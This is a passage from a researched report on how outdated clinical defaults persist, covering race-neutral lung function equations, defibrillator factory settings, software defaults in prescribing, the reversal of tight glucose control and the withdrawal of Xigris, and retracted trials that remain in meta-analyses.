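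GLI Global also covers only spirometry. A full lung test includes total lung capacity and a measure of how well gas passes into the blood, and the equations guidelines now recommend for those two measures come from White populations. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) recalculated tests from 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 89% of them Black. Switching the spirometry equation raised the share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 from 37.4% to 52.1%. Switching the lung-capacity equation raised the share with an abnormally low capacity from 6.7% to 40.8%.

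Part of that jump came from the equations Grady had used before. Its lung-capacity equation for men dated from 1964, was based on supposedly healthy people, many of whom smoked, and came with a further 12% reduction for Black patients. A hospital with a newer equation would see a smaller change.

Software can in principle recalculate an old percentage from the stored volume and the patient's details, because the measured litres do not change. The British statement says that laboratories will need to do this. But Russell and colleagues doubt that altering completed reports is feasible, and their laboratory instead added a message to new reports warning doctors that the reference values had changed.

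### Payments and jobs tied to the old number

Many institutions outside the laboratory have written percent predicted into their rules. The American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* uses it to rate impairment in injured workers. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) traces the Guides' adjustment for Black workers to the second edition, in 1984. The Guides' editorial panel agreed in July 2024 to recommend GLI Global, but a year later the change was still waiting for the next update. Most states use some edition of the Guides in workers' compensation, and several name an outdated edition in law, so they will have to amend the law to adopt the change.

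Federal rules on race-based lung equations conflict. Khazanchi and colleagues report that regulations from the workplace safety agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the occupational health institute require these equations in certain programmes. But anti-discrimination rules that took effect in May 2025 require health care providers to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by clinical tools, and the government's guidance mentions race-based lung equations. A hospital that keeps the old equation may therefore break the anti-discrimination rules, even though other federal rules require that equation for some of its tests.

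The veterans' disability schedule assigns a 10% rating for an FEV1 of 71% to 80% of predicted, and a 30% rating for 56% to 70%. If both men in the example were veterans with a service-related lung condition and were rated on FEV1 alone, both would get a 10% rating under the 2012 equations. Under GLI Global, the Black man's rating would rise to 30%, and the White man, at 81% of predicted, would get no rating.

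The *New England Journal* study projected such effects for the whole country. Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations Would Affect Disease Classification* (2024) and Lapid (2024), in *US race-neutral lung assessments to have profound effects, study finds*, report these figures among others:

| Outcome | Projected change with GLI Global |
|---|---|
| Impairment without blocked airways | 2.34 million more Black people; 5.3 million fewer White people |
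| Fitness for firefighting | 754,000 more Black people disqualified; 1.27 million more White people eligible |
| Expected wait for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter for Black and Asian patients; 1.1 days longer for Hispanic and White patients |

The firefighting figures count people whose results would cross the cutoff, most of whom will never apply for the job. The effect on transplant waits is small. The effect on disability payments is larger. The study projected that annual payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion, while payments to White veterans could fall by $0.5 billion.

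Changing the equation does not make these cut-offs more valid. Khazanchi and colleagues argue that the cut-offs never had good evidence behind them, because resting lung volumes poorly predict whether someone can do a particular job. They propose accepting both equations for a limited period, so that people do not suddenly lose payments, and inviting workers whose impairment the old equations underestimated to reapply. The invitation to reapply follows the transplant network's correction of kidney waiting times.

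### The Veterans Affairs pause

The Department of Veterans Affairs treats lung disease and also pays compensation for it, so a change in lung equations would affect both. The department had ordered all its laboratories to adopt the new kidney equation by a fixed date, but some of its hospitals switched to race-neutral lung equations before the national office did. The Jesse Brown medical centre in Chicago switched on August 1, 2022, eight months before the society's recommendation, and persuaded its regional network to follow. *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* (Sporn, Conner and colleagues, 2024), a letter from doctors at the centre, reports that six of the network's eight facilities had switched.

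*Reply to* (List, Au and colleagues, 2024), a published response to the Chicago doctors from officials and researchers at the department, reports that about 30% of the department's facilities had switched when it asked the field to pause. Their main worry was lung cancer. Surgeons use percent predicted to judge whether a patient can safely lose part of a lung. GLI Global lowers that percentage for Black patients, so surgeons who keep the same cut-off may refuse an operation they would previously have offered. The department had eliminated racial differences in lung cancer treatment and deaths among its patients, and its internal data suggested that the new equation could lead doctors to consider Black and Asian veterans for surgery less often. The change might therefore give a Black veteran a larger disability payment but a lower chance of surviving cancer.

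The officials also thought the society had too little evidence about patient outcomes, and that changing benefits and care along racial lines could raise constitutional questions. They did not defend race-specific equations, and the department's ethics centre had concluded that using race lacked sufficient ethical justification.

Vyas and Levy attribute the pause to both research on cancer surgery and the *New England Journal* projections. The timing suggests that the projections did not start the delay, since they were published in May 2024 and the department was already planning focus groups and further data collection in 2023. But the projections may well have prolonged it.

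The Chicago doctors accept that the new equation could keep some Black patients from surgery and cause some White veterans to lose their benefits. They want better ways to assess surgical risk and disability, but see no reason to keep the old equation in the meantime. Their argument would be stronger if those assessments were ready. Until they are, a hospital could at least tell its surgeons when a patient's percentage has fallen because the equation changed, which would address the most dangerous effect without waiting for a national policy.

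In July 2024 the department was doing its own study of how the change would affect benefits. It expected a smaller effect than the published projections and hoped to have a new policy by September 2025, according to STAT's *Weed, dogs, teeth, and cash* (2024). In May 2026, Vyas and Levy still described the transition as suspended and mentioned no new policy. The department had asked only for a halt to further rollout, so both equations remained in use across its hospitals, and a Black veteran's FEV1 of 2.45 litres could be classified as normal at one hospital and abnormal at another.

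## Factory settings in implanted defibrillators and trials of changed defaults

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a battery-powered device, usually placed under the skin of the chest, that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm with rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock. It compares the heartbeat with its programmed limits and acts within seconds, so an outdated setting takes effect without human review. By contrast, a doctor reads the number from a kidney or lung equation and may question it.

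The manufacturer programs a nominal setting into each device before delivery, and the doctor who implants it can keep or change that setting. The setting then stays until somebody reprograms that patient's device. Researchers can therefore compare new devices, whose settings a manufacturer can change at the factory, with devices already inside patients.

### How a defibrillator decides to act

When a defibrillator treats a fast heartbeat depends mainly on two settings, a heart rate threshold and a duration. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the first step towards treatment comes when the heart rate exceeds the programmed threshold for the programmed time. Some manufacturers express that time in seconds and others in heartbeats. A device set to "30 of 40", for example, needs 30 of the last 40 intervals between beats to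 be short enough. At 200 beats a minute, the beats are 0.3 seconds apart, so this takes at least 9 seconds. The older setting of 18 of 24 takes at least 5.4 seconds.

Doctors used to believe that a low threshold and a short wait were necessary to prevent sudden death. But these settings can cause unneeded shocks, because some fast rhythms start in the heart's upper chambers and don't call for a shock, and some dangerous-looking rhythms stop by themselves within seconds. Unnecessary treatments reportedly account for 30% of the shocks that defibrillators deliver, according to *How Well Do Results From Randomized Clinical Trials … Diffuse Into Clinical Practice?* (Varma, Jones and colleagues, 2019).

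Early evidence for waiting longer before treatment came from PREPARE, a study published in 2008 that used longer detection times and less aggressive programming. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (2026) recounts that 9% of PREPARE patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% under earlier practice. A larger trial, MADIT-RIT, published in November 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming the device. The table gives the wait before treatment in each group.

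| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Suppose a rhythm from the upper chambers drives a patient's heart to 190 beats a minute for 20 seconds. A conventionally programmed device starts treatment after 2.5 seconds, unless another feature recognises that the rhythm comes from the upper chambers. The high-rate device doesn't treat the rhythm because 190 is below its threshold, and the episode ends before the delayed device would start treatment.

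Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate treatment was 79% lower with high-rate programming than with conventional programming, and 76% lower with delayed programming. Deaths were 55% lower in the high-rate group, with a plausible range of 15% to 76%, and 44% lower in the delayed group, though the second reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for a survival benefit is weaker than the evidence for fewer inappropriate treatments, and the benefit may not extend to all patients. *Predictors of Shock-Reduction Programming and Its Impact on Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapies* (Beyer, Harrell and colleagues, 2024), a later study of an American registry, found lower mortality only among patients without ischemic heart disease, the kind caused by narrowed arteries.

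In November 2015, three years after the trial, four heart rhythm societies issued a consensus statement recommending that devices treat only rhythms of at least 185 beats a minute, wait at least six seconds before treating, or do both. This was the nearest thing to a retraction of the conventional settings. It was looser than the trial's settings, because a device could satisfy it without matching either of the programmes that MADIT-RIT had tested.

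### New and existing devices after the trial

Varma and colleagues examined how defibrillators were programmed afterwards, using a database of 232,982 American patients. All had devices from Boston Scientific, which made the defibrillators used in MADIT-RIT, and all used its remote monitoring system. The system records each device's settings, so the researchers could check these without asking doctors.

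Before the trial, 0.5% of new devices had either of its two improved programmes, compared with 13.6% afterwards. The article gives 13.6% as the figure for the year after publication, followed by a rise of less than 6 percentage points over five years. But 13.6% is more likely the average for the whole period from November 2012 to August 2017, because it is based on all implants in that period (15,838 of 116,129). Either way, fewer than a fifth of new devices had the trial settings five years later.

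Many doctors who didn't copy the trial's settings still moved towards them. By the looser criterion that the consensus statement later adopted, uptake was already 40.2% in 2012. It jumped to 57.4% in 2013, the first full year after publication, and reached 70.8% in 2015. Doctors generally preferred to raise the rate threshold rather than lengthen the wait before therapy, even though the trial had found similar benefits from both. Adoption in the same devices could be reported as about 14% or more than 70%, depending on how closely the settings had to follow the evidence to count.

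The consensus statement seems to have changed little. Uptake was 73.2% in 2016, only 2.4 points higher than the year before. Varma and colleagues call the response "startling", and it may be, but most of the doctors who were going to change their practice had probably done so by then, and the statement mainly recommended what they were already doing.

The more serious problem was in devices that patients already had. Of the 91,171 devices implanted before the trial and still in contact with the monitoring system, 58,739 (64.4%) were reprogrammed in person at least once after the trial was published. Only 1,165 of these (2.0%) ended up on the trial's settings, compared with 1.3% at baseline.

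At those visits, the patient was in the clinic, the programming equipment was connected, and somebody changed a setting other than this one. Lack of opportunity therefore can't be the explanation, and the monitoring data can't show what is. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* suggests that doctors may have been reluctant to alter a device until it misfired, or may already have adjusted the ones that had. Either habit would be understandable, but the new settings are meant to prevent the first needless shock, so a clinic that waits for one misses most of the benefit.

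The difference between new and existing devices was much smaller by the looser criterion. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of being on trial settings were about seven times as high for new devices as for reprogrammed older ones, but the odds of meeting the consensus recommendation were only 1.7 times as high. Many older devices already met the recommendation. Clinics applied the recommended programming to just 8.5% of the older devices they reprogrammed after the statement, but some of the other 91.5% would not have needed it.

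Teaching hospitals also had 1.7 times the odds of using trial settings, and practice varied widely from state to state. Three of the five researchers worked for Boston Scientific, which also funded the study. The company had no obvious interest in finding that doctors had neglected its own trial, so these ties may matter less than the choice of patients. Remote monitoring tends to go with better-organised care, and devices outside the system could well have been further behind.

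The problem continued after the older devices wore out. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues examined 1,815 European devices from several manufacturers, implanted between 2018 and 2022 in patients with heart failure. They judged that 68.7% were not programmed to restrict treatment as the guidelines recommend. About a third allowed treatment at 180 beats a minute or below.

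### When the manufacturer changes the setting

In June 2020 Boston Scientific changed its nominal settings to make high-rate programming easier to adopt. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, 2026) looked at what followed in 4,021 patients at 27 Italian centres. These devices sort heart rates into zones, and in each zone they can either treat the rhythm or only record it. The table compares the initial programming of devices implanted before 2020 with that of devices implanted in 2023.

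| High-rate criterion | Before 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest zone (VT-1) only records | 18% | 88% |
| Fibrillation zone starts above 200 beats a minute, with a wait of more than 2.5 seconds | 22% | 61% |
| Middle zone (VT) only records | 19% | 23% |
| All criteria met | 0.3% | 15% |

The combined figure of 15% could not have exceeded the 23% in the third row, so it understates the change. Doctors accepted most of the high-rate strategy but generally left treatment on in the middle zone. Perrotta and colleagues suggest that this caution might be justified for some patients. About 15% of Italian implants go to people who have already survived a dangerous rhythm, and their doctors may want the device to treat slower rhythms too.

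The study had no control group, and two of its authors were Boston Scientific employees. Guidance on how to program each manufacturer's devices had also appeared in 2019, so doctors might have changed their programming without the new factory settings. The best evidence against that explanation is that the criteria moved unevenly. If Italian doctors had adopted the high-rate strategy on their own, the third criterion should have risen with the first two. But the letter doesn't list the old and new nominal values, so it is unclear whether the company left the middle zone unchanged or doctors overrode it.

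The settings of existing devices barely changed. The researchers compared each patient's first recorded programming with the last, a median of about three years after implantation, and found that the number of devices meeting every high-rate criterion rose from 179 to 183 out of 4,021. In the replacement model from the first section, the company had changed the settings of new units but not the rate at which existing ones were corrected. Defibrillators can last more than ten years, so a patient who received one in 2019 might keep the old setting until the 2030s.

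A Spanish study offers a rough comparison between factory settings and persuasion. Loughlin, Datino and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of adoption and impact of evidence-based programming*, followed 3,528 patients with devices from another manufacturer, Medtronic. They counted how many left hospital with the programming from ADVANCE III, a 2013 trial that had tested the 30-of-40 rule against 18 of 24. Over the period they studied, three things happened that might have changed doctors' minds:

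- **The trial's publication in May 2013.** Average use had been 9.3%. It started the next period at 20.8% and then rose by 3.8 points a quarter.
- **A training campaign that ended in January 2015.** Every Medtronic technical consultant in Spain had to attend two one-hour lectures and received a card with the recommended settings. These consultants assist at all implantations of the company's devices, and the campaign told them to advise doctors to use the new programming. Use rose by 2.2 points a quarter afterwards.
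- **The consensus statement in November 2015.** Use started the final period at 40% and stood at 44% when the study ended the following April.

Loughlin and colleagues conclude that the trial mattered more than the training campaign or the consensus statement, but their figures for the campaign are hard to interpret. They report average use of 62.6% in the ten months after the campaign, well above the 45.2% that followed the consensus statement. Either the campaign had a large effect that quickly faded, which is not how they describe it, or one of the numbers is wrong.

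Doctors were much more likely to use the trial programming when the device arrived with 30 of 40 as its factory setting. The adjusted odds ratio is 4.4 in the article's text but 2.5 in its table. If 15% of patients would have received the trial programming without the new factory setting, about 31% would receive it with that setting at an odds ratio of 2.5, and about 44% at 4.4. Even 2.5 is higher than the odds ratio for having a heart rhythm specialist implant the device, which was 1.6 or 1.7.

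Devices with the new factory setting were presumably newer models, implanted later, when more doctors had heard of the trial. The table of predictors doesn't include the date of implantation, so some of the apparent effect of the factory setting may be due to when the devices were implanted. Many doctors also didn't keep to the new default. A device that arrived set to 30 of 40 could still fail the study's definition if the doctor switched on treatment for slower rhythms, and this was one of the main reasons why patients without a previous dangerous rhythm didn't qualify.

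Doctors leave some nominal values unchanged more often than others. *Real World Performance of an Individualized Antitachycardia Pacing Algorithm* describes the programming of patients whose devices had detected a fast ventricular rhythm. In the fibrillation zone, 81% had the nominal count of 30 of 40 beats, while 48% had the nominal count of 16 beats in the slower tachycardia zone. More than 90% had the nominal value for a more technical setting, the shortest interval allowed between certain pacing pulses. Perhaps doctors check familiar settings and trust the manufacturer on obscure ones.

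Medtronic describes its nominal settings as "nearly identical" to the 2019 expert guidance, with three exceptions. One is the nominal 16-beat count, for which the guidance recommends 24. Nearly half of those patients therefore had a setting that following the guidance would have changed. Some of their doctors may have chosen 16 deliberately, but it is unlikely that so many independently settled on the factory's number.

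### Reaching the devices already in use

Between July 2016 and June 2017, a device clinic for American veterans in the Midwest reprogrammed the defibrillators of all 193 eligible patients it saw, whether the devices were new or old. National data suggested that almost no one else did this. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* attributes the clinic's success to a written protocol and a commitment within the clinic to apply it. Staff no longer had to decide at each visit whether the evidence justified a change. The protocol also gave separate settings for each of four manufacturers, so staff didn't have to convert one company's beats into another's seconds.

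None of the 193 reprogrammed patients received an inappropriate treatment during follow-up, compared with six of 254 patients (2.4%) seen at the clinic before the protocol. None of the reprogrammed patients fainted, compared with seven in the earlier group. These numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, so the outcomes are encouraging at best. The 100% reprogramming rate is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a comparison group, but it covers only patients who came to the clinic and whose devices had not already treated a dangerous rhythm.

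Feedback to doctors has worked on a larger scale, though less completely. In the Shock-Less study, doctors at 118 sites received reports comparing their programming with the evidence and with other doctors' practice. The Hospitalist reported that adherence rose significantly among the doctors of 4,131 patients and that the risk of any shock fell by 27%. According to Varma and colleagues, only 19% of devices initially used the longer detection time for fibrillation. Feedback and the accompanying training produced a 20% improvement, including among patients whose devices predated the trials. That is far better than the 2% in the national data, but it still left out many patients.

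Remote programming could remove the need for a clinic visit, but staff don't always use it when it is available. Some implanted heart monitors, which record rhythms but don't deliver shocks, already allow it. *Real-world Characterization and Use of Insertable Cardiac Monitor Remote Programming* followed 8,238 patients with one such monitor. Doctors reprogrammed 24% of the devices and made 82% of the changes remotely. Most changes came within 30 days of insertion. In *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming*, which covered 697 implantations at 23 European centres, staff made only 39% of changes remotely.

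In both groups, doctors seem to have used the feature mainly to tune individual devices, often soon after implantation. Neither study tested whether a clinic could use it to apply a new recommendation to all its patients at once. The American defibrillator data suggest that the need for a visit wasn't the main obstacle, since tens of thousands of patients came in and left with the old settings. Remote access would have saved those patients a trip, but it wouldn't have prompted anyone to look for the outdated value.

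Remote monitoring may be more useful for finding devices with outdated settings than for reprogramming them. Varma and colleagues propose using it to identify the affected patients and call them in. Their study shows that this is feasible. The database already held the programming of every device in it, so the manufacturer could tell which patients had the old default.

### When the recommended settings failed

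Faster correction helps only if the new value is right for the device that receives it. In *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017) describe ten patients whose defibrillators worked normally but did not promptly treat ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Five died of it, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and one was saved by a late shock from the implanted device.

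In nine of the ten, the rhythm had not met the programmed criteria. Seven of those nine had rate thresholds that were consistent with the 2015 consensus statement, but no published trial had tested them on that manufacturer's devices. For these devices, the statement had approximated results from another company's defibrillators, which detect and classify heartbeats differently.

One patient, a 66-year-old man, had a St. Jude Medical device set to treat rhythms above 190 beats a minute. His heart went into a slower abnormal rhythm and then into fibrillation. The device detected the fibrillation and began to charge, but it missed some faint, irregular signals, classified the rhythm as normal again, and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, and he later died of brain damage. Thøgersen and colleagues worked out that the shock would have gone ahead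 with a threshold of 180, the value tested in a trial of that company's devices. The difference of ten beats a minute was well within the range that the experts considered acceptable, but it had interacted with the device's rule for deciding when an episode ends.

Ten cases can't show how often this happens or whether the new settings do more harm than good. By the study's count, 56% of sudden deaths and 11% of all deaths in the period involved fibrillation that went untreated despite recommended programming, but the underlying numbers were very small. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) observe that patients who avoid a needless shock never know it, while a failure to treat a lethal rhythm is recorded in detail. They argue that trials and large registries should therefore count for more than individual cases.

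They are probably right about the overall balance, but they still changed the recommendations in response to the reported failures. Only one of the ten had a rate threshold that a published trial had tested on the same manufacturer's devices, and his defibrillator delivered its first shocks on time, failing only after the sixth. This supports the kind of change Boston Scientific made in 2020, when it moved its nominal settings towards a strategy tested on its own defibrillators. A company that copied the same numbers from a competitor would ship every device with a setting untested on its own defibrillators, and the persistence that makes a good nominal setting useful would make that mistake difficult to undo.

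### Testing the effect of a default

The defibrillator studies show that device settings shifted after a manufacturer changed the factory defaults, but they can't rule out other causes. Hospitals have run better tests in prescribing software, where changing a default is easy and researchers can compare doctors who see the new default with doctors who don't.

Two studies of generic drugs at the University of Pennsylvania suggest that the design of the default matters a great deal. In the first, *Using Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record to Increase the Prescribing of Generic-Equivalent Medications* (2014), Patel, Day and colleagues changed the software for internal medicine doctors so that a search for a drug initially showed only generic versions. Family doctors, whose screens stayed the same, were the control group. Generic prescribing across three types of drug rose by 5.4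 percentage points more among the internal medicine doctors than among the family doctors.

Under the later, more forceful change, the prescription went out as the generic, whatever name the doctor selected, unless the doctor ticked a box to insist on the brand. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) reported that generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. This before-and-after comparison is a weaker design, but a 23-point jump is hard to attribute to a gradual change in doctors' habits. While the first version had altered what doctors saw as they were choosing, this one altered what happened if they did nothing further, which is closer to what a nominal setting does in a defibrillator.

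Opioid prescriptions are a harder test, because doctors have to decide on a quantity and may have firm views about it. Chiu, Jean and colleagues studied a health system that cut its default from 30 pills to 12 (*Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing*, 2018). The median prescription after surgery fell from 30 pills to 20, so surgeons typically overrode the new default but still prescribed less than before. Patients did not ask for significantly more refills, which is some evidence that the smaller prescriptions were adequate.

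A randomised study gives a more cautious estimate. In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments* (2020), Montoy, Coralic and colleagues randomly changed the default at two emergency departments every four weeks, using 5 tablets, 10, 15 or a blank field. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the amount prescribed. Raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets to the average prescription.

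This is strong evidence both that defaults change behaviour and that doctors override them. The effect also works in both directions, so a default set too high years ago, perhaps to match a standard package, would have been adding tablets to prescriptions ever since.

Mechanical ventilators are the closest parallel to defibrillators, since the default is also a setting on a machine. Large breaths can injure the lungs, and although most intensive care doctors endorse smaller ones, many patients don't get them. Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues tried two remedies at a hospital in Bristol, described in *Increasing Compliance with Low Tidal Volume Ventilation in the ICU with Two Nudge-Based Interventions* (2016). They lowered the ventilators' default volume, and they added a large bedside display that showed the volume delivered relative to the patient's ideal weight and gave an alert when it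 was too high.

Both changes helped. Patients received significantly smaller breaths after the default changed, and staff with the display corrected excessive volumes faster and by larger amounts. The study doesn't establish which change was better. A lower default applies from the first breath, but no single setting is right for every body size. With an alert, staff can notice when the setting is wrong for a patient, but it only helps if somebody responds. An alert can also help patients already on a ventilator, for whom a new starting value comes too late.

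Defaults in medical software also cause errors. Sparnon (2013), in *Spotlight on Electronic Health Record Errors*, analysed 324 reports from Pennsylvania hospitals of mistakes involving default values. Most were wrong times or wrong doses, and nearly all caused no harm. In one harmful case, staff accepted a default dose of a muscle relaxant that was higher than they intended to give.

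## Reversed treatments and retracted trials in clinical practice

Intensive care staff maintained tight glucose control themselves by repeatedly testing each patient's blood and adjusting the insulin. No factory setting or software formula kept it in place, so they could have stopped as soon as they learned that it did harm. The practice is therefore a useful test of how far old defaults persist when no machine preserves them.

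### Tight glucose control before and after its reversal

Interest in tight blood sugar control began with a 2001 trial at one hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors there kept surgical patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, and fewer patients died, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, a 2023 research protocol. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* puts the reduction in deaths at 34% but calls the setting atypical. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, two-thirds of the patients were recovering from heart or chest surgery, and each nurse cared for one patient, while nurses in most American units cared for two. When the Leuven team repeated the trial in 1,200 medical patients, tight control did not reduce deaths.

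The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, published in March 2009, compared tight with conventional blood sugar control in 6,104 patients at many hospitals. After 90 days, 27.5% of patients in the tight group had died, compared with 24.9% in the conventional group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Staff recorded 272 episodes of severe low blood sugar in the tight group and 16 in the conventional group.

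Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, tracked how American intensive care units responded to both results. They used records of 353,464 patients admitted to 113 units from 2001 to 2012, and classified each patient by the most abnormal glucose reading on the first day. A reading of 80 to 110 counted as tight control, below 70 as dangerously low, and 180 or more as high. They then looked for a change in level or slope when each trial was published.

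Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients were in the tight range and 3.0% had low readings. Afterwards, the share in the tight range grew by 1.7% a quarter in relative terms, and the share with low readings grew by 2.5%. Over the roughly 29 quarters between the two trials, those rates would bring tight control to about 28% of patients and low readings to about 6%. After NICE-SUGAR, the share in the tight range did not change. The share with low readings fell at once by 22.4%, then stopped falling. That drop would leave it at nearly 5%, still well above the original 3.0%.

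These figures measure patients' blood sugar, so they are only indirect evidence of what doctors were trying to do. The 17.2% who were in the tight range before the Leuven trial's results were known presumably got there mostly without intensive insulin, and similar patients would have kept appearing in the data whatever doctors did after 2009. But such patients can't explain why the increase after 2001 didn't reverse. The sudden fall in low readings suggests that staff kept the target but became more careful, perhaps by testing more often or aiming for the upper end of the range.

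Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, studied the two years before and after NICE-SUGAR in two of the countries where the trial took place. They assumed that a unit practised tight control if its median patient had an average first-day glucose below 116 mg/dL.

| | United States | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care units | 113 | 49 |
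| Patients | 353,464 | 176,505 |
| Tight control before NICE-SUGAR | Rising since 2001 | Not practised by any unit |
| Glucose control afterwards | No change in the share of patients in the tight range | Average rose from 143 to 145 mg/dL |
| Readings of about 70 mg/dL or lower | Fell by 22% | Fell by 14% |

In both studies, glucose control barely changed after the trial and low readings became less common. But the Australian and New Zealand study isn't evidence that tight control persisted, because its units had never practised it. Their patients' average glucose was already about the same as that of the trial's conventional group. Since low readings still fell by 14% in these units, some of the American fall may have had little to do with abandoning tight control.

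Asking doctors would have made tight control seem more common than it was. In a study published in 2003, 41% of Australian and New Zealand units said they used tight control for at least some patients, although average first-day glucose at the time was about 157 mg/dL. Kaukonen and colleagues also cite a German study in which 65% of units believed they practised it for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while 6% of those patients were in the range. A survey taken after 2009 could easily have recorded a large fall in a practice that units had mostly reported rather than carried out.

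Some units did change course. At Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, the average glucose of patients with septic shock rose gradually from 103 to 137 mg/dL, and low readings became less common, according to Jones, Bond and colleagues (2015), in *IMPACT OF TRIALS ON CLINICAL PRACTICE*. They place the rise between the second Leuven trial and NICE-SUGAR, so the hospital doesn't seem to have been reacting to a single paper. *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports that average glucose also rose in seven Dutch units between 2008 and 2014, and tracks when units changed the thresholds in their written guidelines. Perhaps units can more easily drop a practice they adopted through a written rule, because someone can rewrite the rule. Neither study had a comparison group that could test this.

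Outside intensive care, doctors were slow to relax a similar target. The American Diabetes Association warned that intensive glucose control could raise the risk of death for some people with type 2 diabetes. Even after that warning, fewer than a quarter of patients with very low long-term blood sugar (an HbA1c below 6.0%) had a drug stopped or a dose cut, according to the American College of Physicians' *Treatment deintensification uncommon in type 2 diabetes* (2017). Not all patients at that level would have needed a change, since some may have been taking drugs that carry little risk there.

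### A drug that left the market

Eli Lilly sold activated protein C as Xigris, a treatment for severe sepsis. American regulators approved it in November 2001, the month the Leuven trial appeared, and its use ended abruptly ten years later.

Lilly had agreed to run a new trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, as a condition of keeping the drug on the European market. In that trial, 26.4% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 24.2% of those given a placebo. Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide on October 25, 2011. The American drug regulator, the FDA (2011), told doctors not to start new patients on it, to stop giving it to current patients and to return all remaining stock. Britain's guidance body, NICE (2011), then withdrew its advice on the drug because it was no longer available.

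The evidence against activated protein C was weaker than the evidence against tight glucose control. The gap in death rates was similar, at 2.2 percentage points in PROWESS-SHOCK and 2.6 in the glucose trial, but PROWESS-SHOCK had only 1,696 patients and its gap could easily have been due to chance. Eli Lilly's *Lilly Announces Withdrawal of Xigris® Following Recent Clinical Trial Results* (2011) reported no new safety findings, only that the trial had failed to show that the drug saved lives. Yet doctors stopped using the drug completely, while American intensive care units kept as many patients as before in the tight glucose range.

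One company controlled the supply of activated protein C. Once the drug was withdrawn, doctors who still preferred it could no longer get it, much as users lose access to a retired AI model. Nobody could withdraw tight glucose control in the same way, because hospitals need insulin for patients with diabetes and the harm came from the glucose target, not the drug. *Early adoption of critical care interventions is unjustifiable without concomitant effectiveness study* (Gershengorn, 2020) includes this difference in a diagram of how treatments come and go. The diagram shows rapid abandonment in one case, where regulators are assumed to rescind approval and the treatment becomes unavailable.

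But few patients were still getting the drug when it was withdrawn. *Adoption and de-adoption of drotrecogin alfa for severe sepsis* (Kahn and Le, 2016) used Medicare records to track its use among older Americans. Use peaked in 2003 at 5.87 per 1,000 hospital stays for severe sepsis, then fell gradually, halving about every 2.6 years on average. By 2010 it was down to 0.94, a drop of 84% before the company withdrew the drug.

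Doctors can change their practice even when a product stays on the market. At the London trust, steroid use in septic shock fell after a 2008 trial, although steroids were still available. Jones and colleagues suggest that doctors drop a treatment quickly when its expense or its harm to patients is easy to see. The American glucose data fit this idea quite well. Dangerously low readings, which a nurse can see within the hour, fell at once, whereas a difference of 2.6 percentage points in deaths at 90 days isn't visible to anyone at the bedside.

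### Retracted trials inside reviews and guidelines

A retracted trial can also keep influencing treatment through other papers that used its results. Doctors seldom base a treatment on one trial. They rely on guidelines, which are based on systematic reviews. These reviews gather all the trials on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. Retracting a trial doesn't remove its results from the meta-analyses that already include them.

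The VITALITY study measured how often this happens. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started from 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They then repeated 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses with the retracted trials left out. After allowing for overlap between reviews, they estimated how often the result changed:

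| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| Effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

About four in five of the affected meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results when the retracted trials were removed. Results were most likely to change where there were few trials, since one bad trial among 20 has little weight. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. A smaller study, summarised by GPnotebook, found that significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%.

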